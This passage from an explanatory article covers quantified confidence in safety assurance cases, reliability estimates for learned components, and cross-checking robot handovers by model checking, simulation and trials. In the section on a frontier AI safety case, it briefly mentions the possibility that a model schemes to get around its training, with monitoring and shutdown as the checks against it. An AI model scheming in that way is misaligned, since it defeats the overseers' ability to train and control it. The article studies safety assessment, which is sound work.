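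In the worst case, the whole 90 per cent sits at exactly one in 10,000, since a lower failure rate would make a clean test record more likely. The other 10 per cent sits just above one in 1,000, where a robot that breaks the claim has the best chance of slipping through. Write θ for the starting confidence of 0.9, ε for 0.0001 and p for 0.001. After n failure-free demands, confidence in the claim is at least

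θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

Confidence reaches 95 per cent after 830 demands and 99 per cent after 2,663. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent confidence needs 3,270 demands to reach 95 per cent, more than the 2,995 given by the simple formula.

Bloomfield and Rushby refer to work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that combines judgement with failure-free operation to obtain credible worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. The method uses worst-case assumptions for everything the assessor does not specify, but it does not test whether the stated belief is justified. If an assessor states 90 per cent confidence without good grounds, the robot will undergo over 2,000 fewer tests than it needed.

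### From the subclaims to the whole argument

The claim "the robot fails at most once in 1,000 demands" contains a probability, and confidence that the claim is true is a second probability. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A forecaster may say that tomorrow will probably be sunny, and past forecasts may show how much to trust the forecaster.

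Opinions differ on whether to quantify this second kind of confidence for a whole assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious qualitative concerns about the space shuttle's O-ring seals in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

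The simplest calculation starts with confidence in the evidence and works up the argument one step at a time. For example, a claim might depend on twenty subclaims, all of which must be true, with 99 per cent confidence in each. If the subclaims are independent, their confidences multiply, giving 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.82. If nobody knows how the subclaims depend on each other, the doubt in the claim is at most the sum of the twenty doubts of 0.01, which is 0.20, so confidence in the claim is at least 0.80. It could be as high as 0.99 if the same hidden mistake would make all twenty subclaims false together.

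Bloomfield and Rushby used to propose calculating confidence in a top claim by either multiplying the confidence in its subclaims or adding up the doubts about them. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the resulting confidence is always very low and hardly depends on the structure of the argument. For example, with a hundred subclaims at 99 per cent confidence each, multiplying gives 0.37 and adding the doubts gives no assurance at all. The calculated confidence may well fall when an engineer replaces one bold step with five careful ones, even though the change improves the argument.

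### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Other researchers had proposed more elaborate calculations. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which the probability at each node depends on the nodes that feed into it. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, which separates belief that a claim is true from belief that it is false and treats the rest as uncertainty. The twelfth used weighted averages.

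For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' own example, then changed it to see whether the technique would give an implausible result. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the purpose.

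One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, who score each claim by how sufficient its support is. When an argument covers a list of hazards, the top claim's score is the average of the scores for the hazards. In the counterexample, a hypothetical system has 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs show that the engineers have eliminated the first 20, and each of these claims scores 0.8. Fault analysis and testing support the claim about the last hazard, and that claim scores 0.815. The average is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.801.

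If someone typed the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, the proof would not show what it should, and the score for that hazard would drop to 0.05. The average would become (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.765. That is still far above the uncertainty of 0.096, so the argument would remain acceptable by the standard that Ayoub and colleagues appear to use. The good evidence about the other hazards would hide the fact that nobody has shown hazard 20 to be under control.

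Graydon and Holloway also object that the result depends on how engineers count hazards. If the engineers describe the first nineteen as one broad hazard, only three scores remain (0.8, 0.05 and 0.815), and their average is 0.555, even though the system and its faults have not changed.

Another counterexample involves a belief network by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues for the argument "hazards A and B are gone, so the system is safe". This argument depends on the list of hazards being complete. Yet when Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 89.996 to 86.404 per cent. It fell so little because a table in the network sets the probability that the premises are adequate at 0.8 or higher, even when the list is incomplete. With 90 per cent confidence that the listed hazards are gone, confidence in safety could never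 fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, however bad the list was.

A technique by Sunil Nair and colleagues fails for a different reason. One question in its hazard log questionnaire is whether there is information on the competency of the staff. Engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could earn top marks, because records of that history would count as such information.

Very little evidence supported the techniques. Most proposals offered a single illustrative example, and only two included any empirical assessment. In one, Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 master's students to judge simple arguments, and the calculated answers differed from the students' by roughly one category on a verbal scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the calculation, so the agreement might not hold for other arguments. In the other, Nair and colleagues asked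 21 safety experts whether their approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed, but their opinions do not establish how well the approach works.

Graydon and Holloway hold that anyone who proposes a technique must show that typical analysts get trustworthy results with it, though they do not dispute the underlying probability theory. They suggest three tests. Different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results, different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and high scores should go with fewer accidents. They add that the first test is necessary but not sufficient, since a technique that always returns "medium" would pass it.

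### Choosing the formula to fit the subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for calculating confidence in December 2025. It requires reviewers to accept the argument as logically sound and resolve every defeater before any calculation. The calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways the parent claim could be false as an area of concerns, and ask how much of that area the subclaims together eliminate.

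If the subclaims cover separate parts of the area covered by the parent claim, confidence in the parent claim is a weighted average of confidence in the subclaims. In one example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30 per cent from hazard 2 alone, and 10 per cent from everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5 per cent. Confidence in the side claim that these three cases are separate and complete is 99 per cent, which reduces confidence in the parent claim to 89.6 per cent when the two figures are multiplied.

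The choice of formula greatly affects the calculated confidence. The table shows Bloomfield and Rushby's results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, before any side claim.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | product | 0.612 |
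| All needed, each building on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate shares of the risk, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | weighted average | 0.865 |
| Same concerns, complete overlap | highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Same claim, independent lines of support | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the second and third subclaims, assuming the earlier ones are true. Choosing the wrong row can cause a bigger error than misjudging the confidence in all three subclaims by several percentage points.

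A weighted average is correct when exactly one of the separate cases will arise and the weights are their probabilities. A claim that the robot is safe in each of twenty aisles needs a different calculation, because one dangerous aisle makes it false. With 99 per cent confidence in each aisle, averaging gives 99 per cent, but multiplying gives 82 per cent.

For more complex dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that people draw a belief network for the particular argument. Software can't derive the network from the assurance case, because the case doesn't record how its subclaims influence one another.

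They say that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and the new arithmetic supports this for the hazard list. They treat the list's completeness as a side claim, so they multiply by the confidence in it. With 90 per cent confidence that the known hazards are gone, 85 per cent confidence in the list gives 76.5 per cent overall, and 99.9 per cent gives 89.9 per cent. If confidence in the list were 0.1 per cent, overall confidence would be about 0.1 per cent, as it should be.

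The system with 21 hazards is a harder case for Bloomfield and Rushby. An equally weighted average still turns 0.801 into 0.765, and they acknowledge that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They answer that reviewers would already have rejected the claim about hazard 20, so the calculation would never take place. That is a fair description of the procedure, but it relies on the reviewers for protection. If they fail to notice the wrong premises in the proof, the mistake won't be visible in the final number. Someone who looks at the confidence in each subclaim may still spot a weak one, provided that whoever estimated it was suspicious enough to give it a low figure.

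They call the objection about counting hazards contrived. In their version, one subclaim has a confidence of 95 per cent and the other 50, so the average is 72.5. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9. They reply that an argument usually divides in a natural way, and that smaller pieces of evidence would justify less confidence. A better reply is that, under their own formula, the average stays at 72.5 per cent if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced. The distortion appears only when every subclaim counts equally, so somebody has to justify the weights.

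Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and examples, but report no trial in which assessors used it. They have dealt with particular counterexamples, but have not yet supplied the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They see the numbers only as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and for deciding how much effort a less critical system deserves.

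Assessors can also use their confidence in an argument to correct an overly optimistic claim about risk. Suppose an argument concludes that a system causes an accident once in a million hours, and assessors are 99 per cent confident in the argument. If it is wrong, they think the rate could be once in 1,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that weights the two rates by the probability that the argument is right or wrong. Here it gives 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.000011 accidents per hour. That is about eleven times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

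### Trying it on a frontier AI model

In February 2025, before the new method appeared, Barrett and colleagues' *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the older calculations. It starts from an existing template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it cannot help attackers. The template relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet.

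The team expanded a small part of that argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim had three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the developer switches the model off within one more day. One side claim was that these activities follow each other without delay. Three more covered the evidence, including one that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown was representative of real conditions.

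The team invented illustrative probabilities for all seven elements. Combining the evidence with its side claims gave confidences of 0.48 for detection, 0.81 for the update and 0.56 for the shutdown. Multiplying everything together gave an overall confidence of about 0.2. Adding the doubts took the result below zero, so they rounded it up to zero.

These results mostly reflect the low figures the team put in. Their second calculation avoids this problem by starting from the desired overall confidence. To reach 95 per cent overall, each of the seven elements would need a confidence of about 99.3 per cent with either method. The team considers that extremely hard to achieve for claims about future attackers and about whether executives would switch off a profitable product. A complete safety case has many more elements, and 95 per cent may be too low for a severe risk.

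Bloomfield and Rushby later recalculated the example with their new method. The three activities build on one another, so the right formula is the product, which again gives about 0.22 for the three subclaims. They regard this result as exact and the earlier one as an approximation. The figure may still be too low for the claim about seven days. If detection takes two days but the update only three, the developer meets the deadline even though the first subclaim is false. The calculation does not account for such slack, but an argument built around the total time could.

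To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. The team first tested this panel on 100 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. By their measure, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters.

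The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template was to be valid. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including the concern that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It put the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, at 19 per cent. The estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions.

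*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* presents this stability as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can vary widely. But copies of one model share its training and therefore its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel also gave seven very different worries nearly the same probability, so it may have been returning a general impression of "fairly likely". The Metaculus questions do not settle this, because they were about other subjects and had outcomes that anyone could check.

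Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the calculated figures are useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments but not as an absolute measure of confidence. For example, they suggest using the figures to decide which defeater to investigate first, weighing how much each one could reduce confidence in the top claim, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to find out.

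Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that better arithmetic would not solve. Monitoring is meant to catch unforeseen attacks, but some doubt will always remain about whether it can. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer may accept a residual doubt only after assessing its risk, which means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. There is no sound basis for either estimate when nobody can yet describe the attack. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, with an argument that the damage would stay tolerable even if an unknown attack got through.

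## What rigor can mean for components learned from data

Aircraft makers have to show that a flight-control system will fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a billion hours of testing would take more than a century, even with 1,000 copies running side by side.

Most of the confidence therefore has to come from understanding the critical components, which gives engineers good reason to believe before testing that the components have few or no faults. If the engineers are 95 per cent confident of this, n failure-free hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely, by the conservative Bayesian inference described above. Without that prior confidence, n failure-free hours give only about even odds of another n.

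Nobody understands a trained neural network, with its millions or billions of numerical weights, this well. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists eight steps in engineering critical systems, from describing the environment to completing the assurance case. Learned components make two of them difficult: specifying how the system works, and verifying that the specification and its implementation meet the safety requirements. An assessor then has little basis for prior confidence and must again rely on counting tests.

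Engineers can respond by relying on the network as little as possible, by measuring how often it fails, or by arguing more carefully about the conditions it must handle.

### Relying on the learned part as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability perspective, in which assurance rests only on parts that engineers understand almost completely. These parts act as guards for the learned components, checking the system's behaviour during operation and intervening if the system is about to break a safety rule. In the opposite approach, the trustworthiness perspective, assurance rests on how people trained, tested and analysed the learned components themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and expect practical systems to need some of each.

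Guards work best when the safety rule concerns something simple to measure. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, so the claim that it stays inside does not depend on the AI that flies it. Engineers can also change the task to make a guard possible. For instance, if a driverless shuttle bus runs on its own closed track, it does not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic and pedestrians.

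Perception is much harder to guard. Conventional software can use the laws of motion to check whether a car's planned manoeuvre is safe, but it needs the positions of other road users. If those positions come from the same network that the main system uses, the check will also miss any pedestrian the network misses.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that perception can fail even when the sensors detect an object. The car's radar detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way to combine sensors, and say newer methods are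 better but nobody knows how to assure them.

A car can carry a simpler guard that uses no learned perception and brakes for any obstacle ahead. But such guards cover only some hazards. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A simple guard may also brake hard for an empty cardboard box.

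Another option is to add a second network with a different design and different training data. If each network fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this calculation because there is no feasible way to confirm independence, and some scenes are hard for any perception system. In San Francisco, for example, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, a situation that probably no test set had included.

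They therefore use the second network to support a smaller claim. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns less frequent. In a car, the second network could similarly reduce how often the emergency brake has to act. Modest confidence in this claim is enough, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary hard stop, provided the brake covers the hazard.

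Open-ended language tasks are also difficult to guard because the hazards depend on what people use the model for, and its developer cannot know all the uses. When a user asks for a text to be rewritten, a guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker who wants help from a student committing plagiarism. Guardrails inside the model rely on its interpretation of the situation, so they repeat its mistakes. External checks work better when the output is something like a schedule or program code. A conventional verification tool can check such output regardless of how the model produced it, but this establishes only the properties that the tool checks.

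Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that experience in use will remove the serious failures of general-purpose models. They borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, the first system's developers have seen practically all its faults and can repair them. The second system's developers have seen only 1 per cent, so repairing those would barely reduce the failure rate. Developers don't know in advance which kind of system they have, although Bloomfield and Rushby think difficult driving situations resemble the second.

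### Measuring reliability cell by cell

Even a well-guarded network has to be good enough that the guard seldom acts, and this has to be checked. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input from its operational profile.

Assessors usually evaluate a learned component by counting its errors on a test set. But a tiny change to an image can change a network's answer, so one correct answer is weak evidence about similar images. Dong and colleagues therefore also test the neighbourhood around each data point. They require the answers there to be correct as well as stable, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is stable but useless.

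Their method has four steps:

1. **Divide the input space into cells.** Each cell should be so small that every input in it has the same correct answer. The team measures the shortest distance between two data points with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that.
2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** This uses data that represent the operational profile. Kernel density estimation turns each data point into a smooth bump and adds up the bumps.
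3. **Estimate the failure probability in each cell.** The team generates random inputs inside the cell and counts the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, their label is the correct answer. If it is empty, the network's own majority answer counts as correct. A cell with conflicting labels counts as failing every time.
4. **Combine the cells.** Multiply each cell's failure probability by its share of the inputs, and add up the results.

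Written as a formula, with Opᵢ for the share of inputs in cell i and λᵢ for the failure probability there, the overall failure probability is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector has only three cells, far larger than real ones. The engineers generate 100,000 images in each cell. The detector misses 10 people in ordinary clothes, 200 in hooded coats and 2,000 carrying large boxes. The operator wants it to miss fewer than one person in 1,000. The table uses invented shares for a normal month and December, when the warehouse is cold and busy.

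| Cell | Failure probability | Normal share | Contribution | December share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.60 | 0.00006 |
| Hooded coat | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.00018 | 0.35 | 0.00070 |
| Carrying a large box | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.05 | 0.00100 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.00047 | 1.00 | 0.00176 |

In a normal month the detector misses about one person in 2,100, which meets the limit. If the normal shares are exactly right, the 97.5 per cent upper bound is about 0.00053, allowing for sampling error in the three failure probabilities. In December the same detector misses about one person in 570, which exceeds the limit. A much smaller change would bring the total to the limit of 0.001, since it would take only 2.7 per cent of the people switching from ordinary clothes to carrying boxes.

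With the stored figures for each cell, the engineers can do this calculation before December without another test. They could not do it with a single count of failure-free demands, because that count mixes all the conditions together. But they need to know that the shares will change and have good figures for cells that used to be rare.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility, with points on a square that could stand for traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. Weighting the cells equally gave an estimated failure probability of 0.0030. Weighting them by the estimated operational profile gave 0.0049, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common.

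The 97.5 per cent upper bound was 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. Such a narrow margin is hard to believe, because the calculation assumes that the errors in the cells' estimates are independent, which the team admits is difficult to justify. The shares for neighbouring cells are estimated from nearly the same data points, so if one is too low, the next probably is too.

The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, more than three times the method's estimate. The paper attributes the difference to the classifier's stability in the neighbourhoods tested. But if the test data followed the operational profile, both figures should estimate the same probability. Chance and the rule for empty cells could each explain some of the gap. The rule treats the network's majority answer in an empty cell as correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method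 records no failures there.

Results from two further synthetic datasets fit this second explanation. With sparse data, which leave more cells empty, the test error was 0.080 but the estimate was only 0.0083. With dense data, the two were much closer, at 0.0079 and 0.0052. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for empty cells fails in regions where the network performs worse than random guessing. Having people label a sample of empty cells would show how much this affects the estimate.

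Images make the method harder to apply. In a case study with a simulated underwater robot, each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, so the team could not test every cell. They trained another network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells around the reconstructed images. The result therefore also depends on whether the compression kept everything that matters to the detector.

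To decide how reliable the detector had to be, they traced how a misclassified object could lead the robot too close to an underwater structure. They suggest using the safety record of human divers or remote operators as the benchmark for the whole system, but say the industry still has to collect those data.

A test with a real wheeled robot shows why the measurement is useful despite these problems. The robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The team trained one version of its detector on deliberately disturbed images, a technique that had made their earlier classifiers more reliable. This time the detector's average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates showed that the training could make it less reliable overall, which measuring only its resistance to disturbed images would not have shown.

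The method assumes, among other things, that the data represent the operational profile, the cells are small enough and the labels are correct. The assurance case has to support each assumption as a side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the work meets many of their requirements but object that much of the evidence comes from statistical modelling of the learned components. They would also want checks on the system while it runs.

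### Arguing that the requirements are complete

Better measurements don't help if engineers measure the wrong thing. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, investigators have traced every accident of a modern aircraft to failures in validating the safety requirements, meaning the check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and none to a failure to verify that the system met them. The 737 MAX crashes are an example. Validation is unlikely to be easier for a neural network that drives through a city, since engineers understand such networks less well than conventional software.

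Burton and colleagues analyse what causes uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous AI systems. They recommend causal models of both the environment and the system, so that engineers can state more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. A causal model shows which conditions influence which others, usually as a diagram of arrows.

For the warehouse robot, such a diagram might have arrows from clothing, lighting and floor colour to the contrast between a person and the background. Arrows from posture, shelves and carried boxes would lead to how much of the person is visible. Contrast, visible area and dirt on the lens would each have an arrow to a missed detection. The engineers follow every path and ask which requirement deals with it. They may find requirements for lighting and shelves but none for cleaning the lens. They may also find a conflict,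 for instance if a brighter lamp improves the contrast of dark coats but makes reflective vests dazzle the camera.

The diagram can also reduce the number of combinations to test. Six conditions with three settings each give 729 combinations. If clothing, lighting and floor colour matter only through contrast, and posture, shelves and boxes only through visible area, the engineers could test five levels of contrast with five of visible area, or 25 combinations, for each state of the lens.

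The requirements are complete only relative to the diagram, and proving that the diagram includes every cause that matters is no easier than proving that a hazard list is complete. But a test can refute predictions drawn from the diagram. For example, if the diagram shows floor colour affecting detection only through contrast, then changing the colour while keeping the contrast the same should not affect how many people the detector misses, and if it does, the diagram is missing an arrow.

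That test could well fail for a neural network. The detector may have learned to recognise people partly by the grey floor around them, because most of the training images came from one warehouse. Engineers can diagram much of the environment from ordinary knowledge, but they would also have to diagram the network's internal behaviour, which nobody fully understands.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that engineers will have to establish such causal links using both judgement and measured correlations. It also concludes that assurance for learned components will need statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate, because people can often reason only probabilistically about the conditions that trigger failures. Engineers who use a causal model therefore still need measurements like those of Dong and colleagues, though the model can help them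 choose what to measure.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) turns the causal links in a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures lead to an accident) into a belief network. One of the quantities it evaluates is dataset completeness, meaning how well the data cover the scenarios relevant to the safety goals. This is narrower than completeness of the requirements, because a dataset can cover every scenario that has been listed even if the list omits a relevant condition, such as dirty lenses.

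Burton and colleagues argue that none of this will remove all uncertainty, because the environment and the system are complex. They want engineers to revisit the safety argument repeatedly and be open about how strong each claim is. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify how much remaining uncertainty a regulator should accept.

### Using all three on one robot

Suppose the warehouse robot also has a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot when anything is close ahead. If the robot meets 1,000 people a day, its trained detector misses about one every two days in a normal month and nearly two a day in December. The scanner has to stop the robot for the people the detector misses, so December should bring more abrupt stops rather than more injuries.

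The case for the scanner does not establish whether it detects every person the network misses. If the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the two fail independently, both will miss the same person about once in 21 million encounters, based on the network's normal miss rate of 0.00047.

But dark trousers may both reduce the contrast in the camera image and reflect too little laser light. If 5 per cent of people wear them, and for these people the detector fails with probability 0.005 and the scanner with probability 0.001, each device's overall failure rate can still be the same as before. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, both devices then miss the same person about once in 3.8 million encounters, more than five times as often as they would if their failures were fully independent.

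A causal diagram could reveal this shared cause, and separate measurements for dark and light trousers could supply the figures. But the engineers would first have to think of trousers as a factor. If they don't, separate tests of the detector and the scanner will confirm both failure rates, and the figure of one in 21 million will stay in the assurance case.

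## Checking the same claim by different methods

A log from a large fleet of warehouse robots could expose the mistake about the trousers even if nobody had considered trousers. If the detector and the scanner fail independently, the scanner should miss about one in every 10,000 people whom the detector missed. With the shared weakness, it would miss five or six in every 10,000. The log can show that the failures are not independent because, unlike the original calculation, it does not assume that they are.

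*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) turns this kind of cross-check into a procedure called corroborative verification and validation (V and V). Engineers check one requirement by several methods and compare the results. If the results conflict, the engineers look for the cause, correct it and check again.

### Coverage and realism

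Checking a claim by different methods is worth the effort because no single method covers everything a robot might do in realistic detail. Webster and colleagues combined three methods.

In model checking, engineers describe the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program explores every possible sequence. The team used PRISM, a model checker that also calculates how probable an outcome is. Simulation runs the robot's real control code in a virtual world with gravity and friction, but it tests only a sample of what could happen. Physical experiments are the most realistic, but engineers can run the fewest of them.

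The team's final formal model had 15,623 states, and PRISM calculated the success rate in a fraction of a second once it had built the model. One simulated run took about 69 seconds, so 500 runs would take nearly ten hours on a single computer. The physical trials needed volunteers and an ethics committee. But the formal model contained no distances or speeds, so PRISM could not check the requirement that the robot's hand move slowly near a person.

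Each method also needs its own version of the requirement. The model checker takes a logical formula, the simulator takes monitoring code, and the people observing an experiment work from ordinary text. So when two methods disagree, the fault may be in a model of the system, a version of the requirement, or a software tool.

### Handing over a table leg

The team tried this on BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and waits for the person to say they are ready. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and touching it. At least 95 per cent of handovers had to succeed for use in a factory, while 60 per cent was enough for a research prototype.

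The first method was a formal model, which assumed that the person always did the right thing and that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure was a guess. PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100 per cent, because the modelled robot kept taking readings for up to 100 seconds and a wrong reading only delayed it. On this evidence, BERT 2 met both requirements.

In simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the other 20, the object fell from the robot's hand, an event missing from the formal model. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it lost its grip three times.

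Finally, ten volunteers practised with the robot and then attempted ten handovers each. They completed 88 of the 100, so the robot failed the 95 per cent requirement that it had passed in the first model. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate were 95 per cent and the attempts were independent, 88 or fewer successes would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time.

The 88 per cent figure is less certain for other users. Two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the twelve failures, and eight of the ten worked or studied in robotics. Webster and colleagues limit the result to a "typical use case", in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed.

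### Similar totals, different faults

The causes of failure in simulation and in the measured handovers were completely different, although the overall rates, 80 per cent simulated and 88 per cent measured, look close. There is a more than one in ten chance that two samples of 100 handovers from the same robot would differ by at least that much. The table also includes results from the simulator after the team adjusted it. The sensor rates in the table count only handovers that reached the sensing stage.

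| Outcome | First simulation (100 runs) | Trials with people (100) | Tuned simulation (500 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover succeeds | 80% | 88% | 87.8% |
| Robot loses its grip | 20% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Sensors miss the person's pull | 0% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Sensors misplace the person's hand | 0% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Control program crashes | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can raise false alarms by producing failures that do not happen in reality, or create false confidence by missing failures that do. The first handover simulator did both, and the errors partly cancelled out. Engineers who compared only the total number of failures might have redesigned the gripper, although ten of the twelve real failures came from the sensors.

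A comparison therefore needs to cover more than the final score. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, a 2026 paper on testing cars in artificial rain, recommends checking whether the artificial rain resembles real rain and whether the car's perception responds to both in the same way. For BERT 2, the first check would compare the weight and friction of the simulated object with those of the real one.

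### What agreement is worth after tuning

Webster and colleagues next adjusted the simulator to fit the trials. They replaced placeholder values for the robot's mechanics with more realistic ones, and made the simulated tracking system lose the object in 3.1 per cent of readings. They also lowered the simulated person's minimum pulling force by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1, until the sensor failures roughly matched those in the trials. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers (87.8 per cent) succeeded.

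The formal model took four corrections:

1. The team entered the sensor failure rates from the trials. The success rate stayed at almost 100 per cent, because these were failures per handover and the model applied them to each of many readings.
2. They allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, which brought the success rate down to 90.0 per cent.
3. They added the 2 per cent chance of losing the grip and got 88.2 per cent.
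4. They added a 0.2 per cent chance of a software crash, seen in the tuned simulation, and got 88.0 per cent.

The three methods now gave 88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 per cent. The paper reports an average of 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1, and concludes that the agreement justifies more confidence than the experiments alone would.

Most of that agreement was built in, because the final formal result is the product of four success rates, 0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969, and the last three come from the trials. If the volunteers had succeeded only 70 times, correcting the model in the same way would have given about 70 per cent. The margin of 0.1 is also misleading, because it measures the spread between three figures that depend on one another. Taken alone, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 93 per cent.

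Making the results agree was still useful. It exposed the missing grip failures and the confusion between readings and handovers. In one of the tuned simulator's 500 runs, the robot's control program also crashed while waiting for the software that plans its movements, a failure nobody had tuned the simulator to produce. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 trials. The crash may never occur on the real robot, since the simulation could have overloaded the computer, but Webster and colleagues sensibly treat it as real until someone shows otherwise.

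There is more reason to trust a tuned simulator when it correctly predicts results that its makers did not use to tune it. For example, the first five volunteers completed 43 of 50 handovers and the other five completed 45. If the team had tuned the simulator only to the first group, it would have predicted about 86 per cent for the second, close to the 90 per cent they achieved. Predicting results for a heavier object or untrained users would be a harder test. In their review of 235 studies of driving simulation, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also separate the real-world data that go into a method from the evidence used to evaluate it.

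The other requirements for BERT 2 offered such a test, with mixed results. One required the robot to hand over the object if the person was ready. It did so in 88 of the 98 trials that got that far, and the formal model gave 88 per cent, but the tuned simulation gave 446 out of 446. The fault lay in the requirement, because the monitoring code counted a person as ready only when the sensors registered them as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

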